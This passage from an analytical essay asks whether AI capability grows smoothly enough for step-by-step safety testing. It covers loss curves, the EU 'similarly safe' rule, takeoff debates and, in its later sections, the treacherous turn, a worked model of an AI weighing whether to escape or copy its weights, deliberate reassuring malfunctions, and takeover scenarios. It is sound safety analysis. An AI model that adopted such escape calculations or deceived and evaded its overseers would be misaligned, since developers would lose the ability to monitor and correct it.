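The model at 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, even though a rise from 40% to 47% looks modest. The rise looks modest partly because the figure is an average per token. Over 1,000 tokens, a difference of 0.15 adds up to 150, so the later model gives the whole passage about 10⁶⁵ times the probability that GPT-4 would. Much of any program is routine, and both models presumably predict those parts well, so the improvement may be concentrated in the few hard parts.

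The next 0.06 to 0.08 would be about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But a developer can't tell from the number which abilities to test for. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.

The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI admits that its test text is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total loss of 900. If a new scheme divides the same passage into 900 longer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the passage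 as well as before. That change of 0.10 is larger than the reported step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, its initial training. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well, teaching it to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

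Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the results. The internal version includes Anthropic's own benchmarks, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's public ones.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
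| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points, so a developer who measured only loss would have seen no step between them. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. Loss is still somewhat informative, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher.

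OpenAI's post-training improved along with its pretraining, so nobody can tell from the loss how much of the new mathematical ability came from better prediction.

According to oaoage, Kaplan also objected that a developer can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the test format, and that if companies agreed to limit loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He added that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' curves fall but not their levels. This problem matters less when a developer makes claims about its own next model. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the path from one model to the next within a family matters most at first.

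Anthropic plans to use several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most useful measure for a claim that the next model won't evade its monitoring. If that ability doubles, the step is large for that claim, even if the loss barely changes.

### Several steps from one model

Raschka divides the work into three parts. Pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and a harness lets it apply it to real work. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and passes their results back to it. Post-training changes the model's weights, but a better harness or longer reasoning adds capability without changing them.

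A system can do much more with extra attempts than it could when the developer tested a single attempt, even if nobody has trained a new model. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 10% of the time. If its attempts are independent and an automatic test can recognise a correct program, ten attempts will produce a solution about 65% of the time. A model that can also run its program, read the error message and try again may do better still.

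These gains have been large. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the effect for reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of public-weight reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit on perplexity pushed those companies to work harder on everything else.

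Anthropic's early policies made some allowance for abilities a model could gain after training. Under the 2023 version, a model counted as dangerous if further work, at less than 1% of the cost of training it, could give it a dangerous ability. The 2024 version covered abilities that outsiders could add with widely available techniques, since customers might fine-tune a model or thieves might steal it. Anthropic conceded that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

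A safety claim has to describe the system's weights, tools, permissions and how long it may reason. If the developer tests a model with a ten-minute limit and then lets it run for a day, the longer limit is a step that needs its own test.

### The EU's rule for similar models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes a formal rule for when a developer may rely on an earlier model's assessment. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control.

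Under the Code, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

- The developer doesn't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
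- The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer then doesn't have to have independent evaluators test the new model for that risk.

The rule works well for the step from GPT-4o to o1. The two have the same loss, but o1 would score higher on reasoning benchmarks and probably fail the second condition. The rule is less clear for a smaller step, such as the three-point index gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The developer may disregard the gain if it doesn't materially increase the risk, but that is much of what an assessment is meant to determine.

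A change in behaviour is harder to measure. For example, a developer might repeat a model's reinforcement learning with slightly different tasks. The new version could get the same scores in biology and hacking, but be better at recognising tests and try to get round its monitoring in real use. The developer foresees no new kind of harm, the benchmarks show no gain, and nobody at the company knows about the change. The model meets all three conditions, so the company can skip the outside evaluation that might have exposed the problem.

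Small updates can introduce behaviour that nobody was looking for, as GPT-5.1's calculator hacking showed, though that was a far milder fault. The rule is therefore easier to defend for biological weapons, where the danger depends largely on what a model knows and can do, than for loss of control, where it also depends on what the model tries to do. Before calling two models similar in their risk of loss of control, a developer would need to test both for evasion under realistic conditions.

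## Does AI capability grow smoothly?

OpenAI's "continuous world" view assumes that a new model is rarely far more capable than the one before it. People have argued about that assumption for almost two decades, often without separating four different ideas.

Progress is continuous if small increases in inputs bring small increases in capability. It is gradual if the successive systems people build are close in capability. It is slow if capability changes little from month to month, and predictable if someone could forecast the next system's abilities before building it.

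Suppose capability rises by one unit whenever inputs grow tenfold. If a developer's inputs grow tenfold each year and it releases a model every six months, each model is half a unit more capable than the last. If inputs start growing tenfold each month, capability still grows continuously and is easy to predict from the inputs, but it no longer grows slowly. The next six-monthly release will be six units more capable than the last. The developer could keep the increase to half a unit by releasing a model every two weeks, but it would have only two weeks to test each one.

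Progress can also be continuous and slow without anyone knowing which abilities will come next. Continuity makes small steps possible, but a developer still has to choose to take them and work out what to test.

### A slightly worse version first

The best-known argument that AI capability grows smoothly comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts, he reasons that anyone who can build an impressive machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing machine would still be very useful, so it should appear first.

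Christiano turned this into a forecast about the economy. World output now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even the "slow" side of this debate expects growth far faster than today's. He also gave the faster outcome about a one in three chance.

Google DeepMind bases its safety plan on a similar assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. The assumption does not cover how fast capabilities rise over calendar time. If AI systems took over AI research, capability might shoot up within a short period, but the assumption would still hold because research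 effort would have shot up too.

This lets DeepMind prepare for the next foreseeable improvements rather than for arbitrarily powerful systems. For example, it can tighten restrictions on models before they can copy their own weights out of the company. DeepMind also thinks iterative deployment helps it prepare, because users are likely to discover abilities the developer missed.

The plan can tolerate some surprises, provided they are rare, confined to narrow abilities and not too large. A jump is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. DeepMind accepts smaller jumps because the harms it worries about most require complex plans, which an unreliable model would probably fail to carry out. This reasoning is weaker for tasks a model can retry. Anthropic's early test for self-copying, for example, counted one success in ten as a pass, so a jump from 0%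 to 10% would matter by that standard.

DeepMind begins with a general argument about technologies that many people are trying to improve. Researchers divide the work into many problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress can come from solving any of them, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so one lucky result makes less difference.

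The company also cites several measurements from 2024. Owen extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in training compute and was off by up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues used a twentieth of a model's compute to predict its average error on 17 tasks to within one point. Ruan and colleagues found that a common factor behind eight benchmarks rose smoothly as compute increased 100,000-fold.

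These are better reasons to expect smooth averages than to trust any particular forecast. With a 20-point error, a model predicted to score 60% could score 40% or 80%. DeepMind also points out that many academic studies vary a model's size while keeping the software around it fixed. If outsiders found a much better way to use a model that was already public, everyone could at once gain new abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

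### Chimpanzees and missing components

Yudkowsky expects the important change to be sudden, and his main example is human evolution. By his account, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Developers might likewise scale up models 100-fold several times with modest results, then do it once more and get a system that could take over the world.

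He also argues that some inventions don't work at all until the last component is in place. The Wright brothers didn't succeed by making a failed plane's wings four times as long, and no slightly worse atomic bomb came before the first one. On this view, the first transformative AI will come from discovering something today's models lack, which making them larger won't supply.

Christiano replies that evolution did not select animals for their ability to do science or build machines. Chimpanzees may therefore have been a few simple changes away from being much better at both, a situation AI researchers call an overhang. AI companies want useful systems, so they will make the easy improvements as soon as they find them, and usefulness should rise more steadily.

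Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look different when people aim for general ability directly, but saw no good reason to expect that they would first build a system with nearly human generality and only a tenth of the practical impact.

I find Christiano's answer stronger for abilities that companies train and measure than for the ones that matter most to safety. He acknowledges that features nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. Companies work hard to improve models' programming, but few would deliberately train a model to evade monitoring. That ability could improve suddenly as a side effect, even while programming scores rose smoothly.

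The research group AI Impacts reviews these arguments and several others in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring most of the progress at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps in progress are still rare. It finds none of the arguments convincing but regards the question as open.

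### Smooth only in hindsight

In *Continuity Assumptions*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit argues that much of the disagreement about AI safety stems from different views on whether AI progress is continuous. If it is, there will be intermediate systems, such as a model that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers could test a model on deception tasks throughout training and stop training when it began to succeed. They would have more than one chance to find an alignment method that works, and each system they aligned might help them align the next.

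A real jump in capability would take those chances away. Kulveit doubts that evidence will settle the matter soon, because people's views rest on deep intuitions and they reinterpret new observations to fit them. He also doesn't think continuity is enough for safety, because people might align each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

A commenter on the essay objected that Yudkowsky and Soares do think people will be able to draw smooth curves afterwards, but don't think anyone can pick out the right curves in advance, or that those will be the ones with the most practical impact. Kulveit answered that he also expects some curves to jump, but mostly ones nobody cares about.

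Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while a rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but people would see that only after learning to measure the AI's IQ.

This is a serious problem for iterative deployment, because a developer has to choose what to measure before building the next system, and may not be able to predict which new abilities it will have, even from a smooth curve like Pachocki's.

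Speed is a separate difficulty. Another commenter imagined a new algorithm that takes an AI from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours, which is continuous by Kulveit's definition but seems to bring none of the benefits he describes. Kulveit replied that developers with good monitoring could still stop training at about human level. A third commenter doubted this because an AI might pretend to have stopped improving. The commenter who proposed the example thought even a year or two would probably be too short, because the safety problems would be hard and competition would prevent a pause.

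### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines how often technologies suddenly improve, using historical records of things like bridge spans, explosives and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each trend, the researchers estimated the past rate of progress and calculated how many years earlier each new record arrived than expected at that rate.

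In their example, a technology stands at 600 units and improves by two units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the new record is 95 years early. The researchers counted anything at least ten years early as a discontinuity and anything at least 100 years early as a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the past trend clear enough for the new record to stand out from it.

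| | All discontinuities | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust discontinuities. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate check of 50 technologies, which found probable big discontinuities in 12.

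Several of the ten events involved a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that planes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly far enough. In 1919 a plane made the crossing nonstop, at about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. Plane speed and range may both have improved steadily, but the transatlantic record jumped once range reached about 1,600 miles.

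A model might get steadily better at each part of a cyberattack but fail to complete one until its weakest skill is good enough, so its ability to carry out attacks could jump suddenly. Grace thinks people could have foreseen a similar jump, the arrival of long-range missiles, by tracking the rising speed of rockets. A developer might likewise foresee a jump in cyberattack ability by measuring the separate skills as well as completed attacks.

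The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that was already bending sharply upwards and that fits the earlier data better.

The study is less reassuring about small steps than its counts make it seem, because it counts only jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, and ten years is a very long time in AI. AI Impacts found no jump that large in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, but its own graph shows one in 2007 worth more than five years. A developer who releases a new model every few months would consider even a one-year jump a large failure of prediction.

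### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have also disputed whether language models' abilities grow smoothly. According to DeepMind's paper, Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models showed almost no ability and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

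Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that the scoring method caused most of the sudden jumps in language models' measured abilities. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer, gets credit only if every digit is right, and has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises from 80% to 95%, the model's chance of getting credit rises from about 11% to 60%.

| Accuracy on each digit | Chance that all ten are right |
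|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

As accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80%, the all-or-nothing score reaches only about 11%. It then climbs to 90% as accuracy on each digit improves by another 19 points. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most apparent cases of emergence in a large collection of tasks came from all-or-nothing scoring or multiple-choice accuracy. Progress looked smoother with measures that gave partial credit.

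But people often need the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong line may not run, and nine correct digits of a ten-digit password won't open an account. DeepMind concedes this point and adds that researchers may have found the smooth measure only because they had already seen the jump.

Ruan and colleagues later showed that they could accurately predict abilities that Wei's group had called emergent. The earlier curves looked abrupt partly because they had few data points. With only five models spread over a huge range of compute, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Owen, however, found that scores on individual tasks were often unpredictable even when the average was predictable. In 2024, Schaeffer's group found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers.

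DeepMind searched this literature for jumps in accuracy from chance to above 90% and found only a few. One was GPT-3's performance on a set of mathematical word problems, and another was GPT-4's on a task that researchers had chosen because language models did badly on it. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute, so testing models with intermediate amounts of compute might have shown gradual improvement.

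Sudden gains can come from changes in prompting as well as from increases in model size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that abruptly improved at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such gains are.

Developers can get some warning of a new ability by sampling many answers to the same problem, since even a rare success shows that the ability has begun to appear. This works only if someone has thought of the problem and can recognise a correct answer.

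### Faster progress since 2024

Smooth progress can still change speed, and AI progress has. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 8 points a year before the change and 16 points a year after. Epoch also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

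The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. But April was several months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of them, so greater use of reinforcement learning and other changes in training probably contributed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. Each time, it fitted the curves using only earlier models, then checked how well each curve predicted the models of the following six months.

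Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best fit the data from Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the researchers couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and its results cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have focused their training. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

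Epoch's published scores give a rough idea of how large the jump was. The best model in May 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.3. In September o1-mini scored 136.4, and in December o1 scored 142.3. At the old trend of 8 points a year, this 10-point rise would have taken about 15 months. It took seven, which put the frontier about eight months ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts wouldn't count that as a discontinuity, but for a developer that releases a new model every few months, it amounts to skipping two or three releases. It also doesn't refute DeepMind's assumption, which concerns inputs. Testing that assumption would require comparing the scores with the computing power and research effort behind each model, whereas Epoch plots the scores against time.

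### Did a 2026 release break the trend?

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* forecast that progress would soon level off unless there was another breakthrough as important as reasoning. Its model treats reasoning as a separate component of capability whose growth would begin to slow around 6 June 2026. The forecast fell below METR's exponential trend from early July.

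AI capability did not plateau. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now top Epoch's index, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks.

The clearest candidate for a break toward faster progress is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a system card on 7 April 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that its predecessor at the frontier, Claude Opus 4.6, was slightly above METR's trend but well within the margin of error. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Opus 4.6 scored 152 and Mythos Preview scored 161 two months later. *Over eight months of progress in two* describes this as more progress than Anthropic would normally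 make in half a year, and raises the question of whether it marks the start of a faster trend.

Anthropic compared the slope of its models' scores before and after an earlier model. As hugobowne notes, the later slope was 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep, depending on which model the company chose as the dividing point. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

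Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied a stricter test, proposing that companies treat progress as dangerously fast when it runs at five times its normal rate for at least three months. Opus 4.6 was too recent for a three-month comparison, so they used Opus 4.5, which had scored 145. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher 134 days later, a gain of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the normal rate, which they put at 16.4 points a year. Measured from Opus 4.6, progress was 3.29 times the normal rate.

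Both figures are below five, but that threshold is a minimum meant to fit several companies' existing policies. Progress at 2.66 times the normal rate would still disrupt most testing plans. The baseline was also high, because it covers the year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of which came after the speed-up that Epoch dates to April 2024.

Anthropic fitted a straight line to its best models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was less capable than Mythos Preview and only one point above the line.

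Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, so it may simply have been a much larger model. If so, its score jumped when plotted against time, but perhaps not when plotted against the resources that went into it. Outsiders extrapolating from past scores would have missed the jump, while Anthropic knew how much larger the model was and had a better chance of predicting it.

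## Can a small gain in capability bring a large change in behaviour?

Even if each AI system is only slightly more capable than the last, its behaviour could be very different. A model with aims its developers don't know about might follow instructions for as long as disobedience would fail, then stop once disobedience would work. This is a serious objection to testing safety claims in small steps, because a developer could follow the procedure correctly and still get the wrong answer.

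### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this change the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an imagined period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Each time, investigators blame the AI's poor judgement. Smarter versions have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a machine with general intelligence and tests it in isolation. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence rises, so the group lets it out, with fatal results.

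The people in this story have good data. The early accidents came from incompetence, which greater intelligence corrects. But greater intelligence doesn't correct a bad goal, and it makes a system with one more dangerous. A developer who counts failures from incompetence and failures from bad goals in a single rate could see that rate fall with every release until the turn.

Bostrom suggests that an AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It could then malfunction on purpose in some interesting or reassuring way. The engineers would study the failure, believe they had learned something, and trust the next system more. This would be a problem for iterative deployment, which depends on developers learning from each release.

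An AI's behaviour can also change suddenly without any deception beforehand. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the final goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, and it gets better at both as it improves. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If someone had asked about its plans the day before, it could have given a true and reassuring answer, because it had not yet thought of the electrodes.

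### A model that weighs its chances

Suppose a model has an aim that conflicts with its developer's, and it sees a chance to copy itself out of the company. Its chance of getting away with this is *p*. Success is worth *V* to the model, and getting caught costs it *C*, since the developer would retrain it. If obeying is worth zero, the model gains on average from trying when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

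*p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*).

If *V* is 10 and *C* is 90, the model should try only when its chance of success is above 90%. The table shows five successive models, each four percentage points more likely to succeed than the last.

| Model | Chance of success | Average gain from trying | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | −10 | Obeys |
| 2 | 84% | −6 | Obeys |
| 3 | 88% | −2 | Obeys |
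| 4 | 92% | +2 | Tries to escape |
| 5 | 96% | +6 | Tries to escape |

Skill rises by the same amount at every step, but the rate of attempts jumps from 0% to 100% between the third model and the fourth. If the developer gave the third model 10,000 such chances and saw no attempts, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.03%. Allowing for the rate to double, it would predict at most 0.06% for the fourth model. A larger sample wouldn't improve the prediction, because the developer would already have measured the third model correctly.

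Smaller steps wouldn't help much either. With steps of one percentage point, the developer would see no attempts at 89% or 90%, then an attempt every time at 91%. However small the steps are, the first model to try will have a more than 90% chance of succeeding.

The chance of success also depends on the model's surroundings. If the company monitors the third model less closely or gives it more access to company servers, the model could cross the threshold without any gain in capability. Better security lowers the chance of success, and the company can improve it without knowing the model's goals.

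The turn in this example is as sharp as possible because the model has one fixed aim, judges its chances perfectly and always acts on that judgement. Real models may have many conflicting tendencies, and may not calculate their chances at all. But the example shows that behaviour can change abruptly even when capability grows smoothly and tests are accurate.

### The critical try

Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on any particular calculation by the AI. He accepts that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, but he argues that they will gather it where mistakes are survivable and have to apply it where a mistake kills everyone. Developers normally train a model by letting it make errors and correcting them, which they can't do if the errors kill them.

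Whatever makes an AI safe has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects that some problems will not appear at lower levels of intelligence, and that others will come back after developers have apparently fixed them. A more intelligent system has more options in the world and may also think in new ways.

He guesses at how many problems will appear late, without knowing the order in which they will arise. He expects that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, will deliberately look better behaved than it is. If this problem arises about midway through the sequence, around half of the others will arise only after AI systems have begun to hide things. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of them and find solutions that still worked when the real problems arrived.

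In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to deciding whether to make a colleague called Bob dictator of your country. If you first made him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abused his power, his good behaviour would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople would be watching and could still throw him out. Readers quoted the supplement at length in a debate over *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak.

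An AI that developers can test safely knows it has no realistic chance of taking over. Developers could simulate such a chance, or study the model's internal workings and predict how it would react to a real one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that both methods rely on a theory of how the AI's mind works, and that the theory's first real test comes when the AI can take over. Its mind may also have changed by then. If AI systems have designed their own successors, those successors may be even less like anything people have studied.

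Gradual progress doesn't remove this difficulty. A town mayor might become a provincial governor and then a minister before becoming dictator, and his conduct in each job would give some evidence of how he would behave in the next. But dictator would be the first job from which no one could remove him.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky supports the argument with cases from engineering. In 1982 NASA sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so NASA couldn't send a correction and permanently lost contact. The Mars Observer probe went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked and built up during an 11-month flight. NASA understood the physics and had flown earlier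 probes, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce the conditions of the flight.

The Viking case is the more useful warning for iterative deployment because developers also rely on being able to correct a model after release. If the model can interfere with its own monitoring or retraining, a fault can disable the means of fixing it. We can't estimate from either case how likely this is for AI. The cases show only that a project can fail on its one real attempt after a great deal of relevant experience.

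### Learning something and learning enough

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Researchers can already build small-scale versions of alignment failures and set goals they can't yet meet for understanding models' internal workings. Both allow ordinary research, with feedback about what works.

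He also disputes the estimate that half of the problems will stay hidden. Researchers can study deception in advance, since it will exist in weaker forms. If they solve it, they can observe the other problems, and if they don't, they fail anyway, so the hidden half doesn't make the whole task much harder.

That answer works only if researchers can tell when they have solved deception. A model that has become better at deceiving them could produce the same test results as one that has stopped.

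Christiano also doubts that training will ever have to carry over across a drastic change, because developers will keep training their systems as intelligence gradually rises. Each correction then has to hold only over a small increase. But in the example of the five models, the first three never try to escape, so there is nothing to correct. The fourth tries and usually succeeds. Continuous training helps if the developer can expose the hidden aim earlier.

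Christiano's other views are less reassuring than his reply. He thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. He expects that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any motive could behave well in training, because good behaviour protects its influence. He also thinks there is a good chance an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup.

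In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, several readers argued over whether he had ever held the view that Christiano rejects. One defended him by comparing him to someone who worries that she won't sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't address her worry. Similarly, the reader argued, what matters is whether people will learn enough in time, and Yudkowsky has always been asking about that. Another reader accepted this but pointed out that a disagreement about quantity remains, and that the essay offers no way to measure how much of what people learn will carry over.

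In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith observes that anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because the water might be poisoned. Nobody worries about this, because the water almost certainly isn't poisoned. An irreversible mistake is frightening only if it is reasonably likely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things, such as landing on the Moon, on the first attempt by practising in similar but less dangerous conditions.

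For Carlsmith, the argument depends on whether people can practise in this way with AI. He singles out the possibility that AI systems will actively work against attempts to learn about their motives, which could prevent such practice. Rocket fuel, by contrast, burns the same way in a rehearsal as in a real launch. The possibility of such resistance is a better reason for pessimism than the mere existence of a critical try, and it is more open to evidence.

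Carlsmith then asks whether a critical try has to happen. He defines a critical try in terms of a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower all humans by trying. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could have such an advantage.

| Who could disempower humanity | What would have to happen | Prospects for preventing this situation |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI | It decides to try | Plausible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop it |
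| A group of AIs able to coordinate | They all decide to join in | Harder, since people may rely on some of these AIs to restrain the others |
| Many AIs acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at around the same time | Harder still, since cutting off communication isn't enough |
| Many AIs acting separately over a long time | They all seek power at some point | Easier than the short version, since people have time to correct each case |

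Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI could ever take over. In the earlier example, this means keeping *p* low instead of relying on the model's motives. Barak's essay adds a reason for hope, which is that people will have increasingly capable AI systems of their own, so their defences should improve too.

Carlsmith's other three cases are harder for a developer who checks one model at a time. Ten thousand copies of a model might together be able to do what one copy could not, and a war or natural disaster could give many different AI systems an opportunity at once. The critical try might then come months after a model's release, without any new model. Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when the critical try is happening.

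### Will weaker systems give themselves away?

Barak's main reply is that hidden aims would show up long before they became fatal. He expects capability to keep rising continuously, with different skills passing human level at different times. In the comments he extends the story of Bob to describe AI systems that began with short, well-defined programming jobs and will go on to do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager of other AI systems. For people to get no warning, every one of them would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else.

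He finds that very unlikely. If people do lose control, he thinks it will be because they had many chances and missed them all, perhaps by explaining away larger and larger failures.

Suppose each of the five models in the example makes this kind of mistake about its chance of success, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each model tries to escape whenever its estimate is above 90%. The last column gives the share of all opportunities in which the developer catches an attempt.

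| Model | Real chance of success | Tries to escape | Developer catches an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 11.5% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 88% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 92% | 65.5% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 96% | 88.5% | 3.5% |

Now the developer gets a warning from the first model, because the developer would catch about five attempts in 1,000 opportunities. The number caught then rises over the next three models, much as Barak expects. But it falls between the fourth model and the fifth, even though the fifth tries more often, because the fifth is better at avoiding detection. A developer that looked only at the attempts it caught might think its latest safety training had worked.

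If the models misjudge their chances by only one point, the developer loses most of the warning. The first two models almost never try to escape. The third tries 2.3% of the time, and the developer catches it in about 0.3% of opportunities. The fourth tries 98% of the time. Barak's reply therefore depends on the order in which abilities develop. People will see early failures if models become good at escaping before they become good at judging whether they can.

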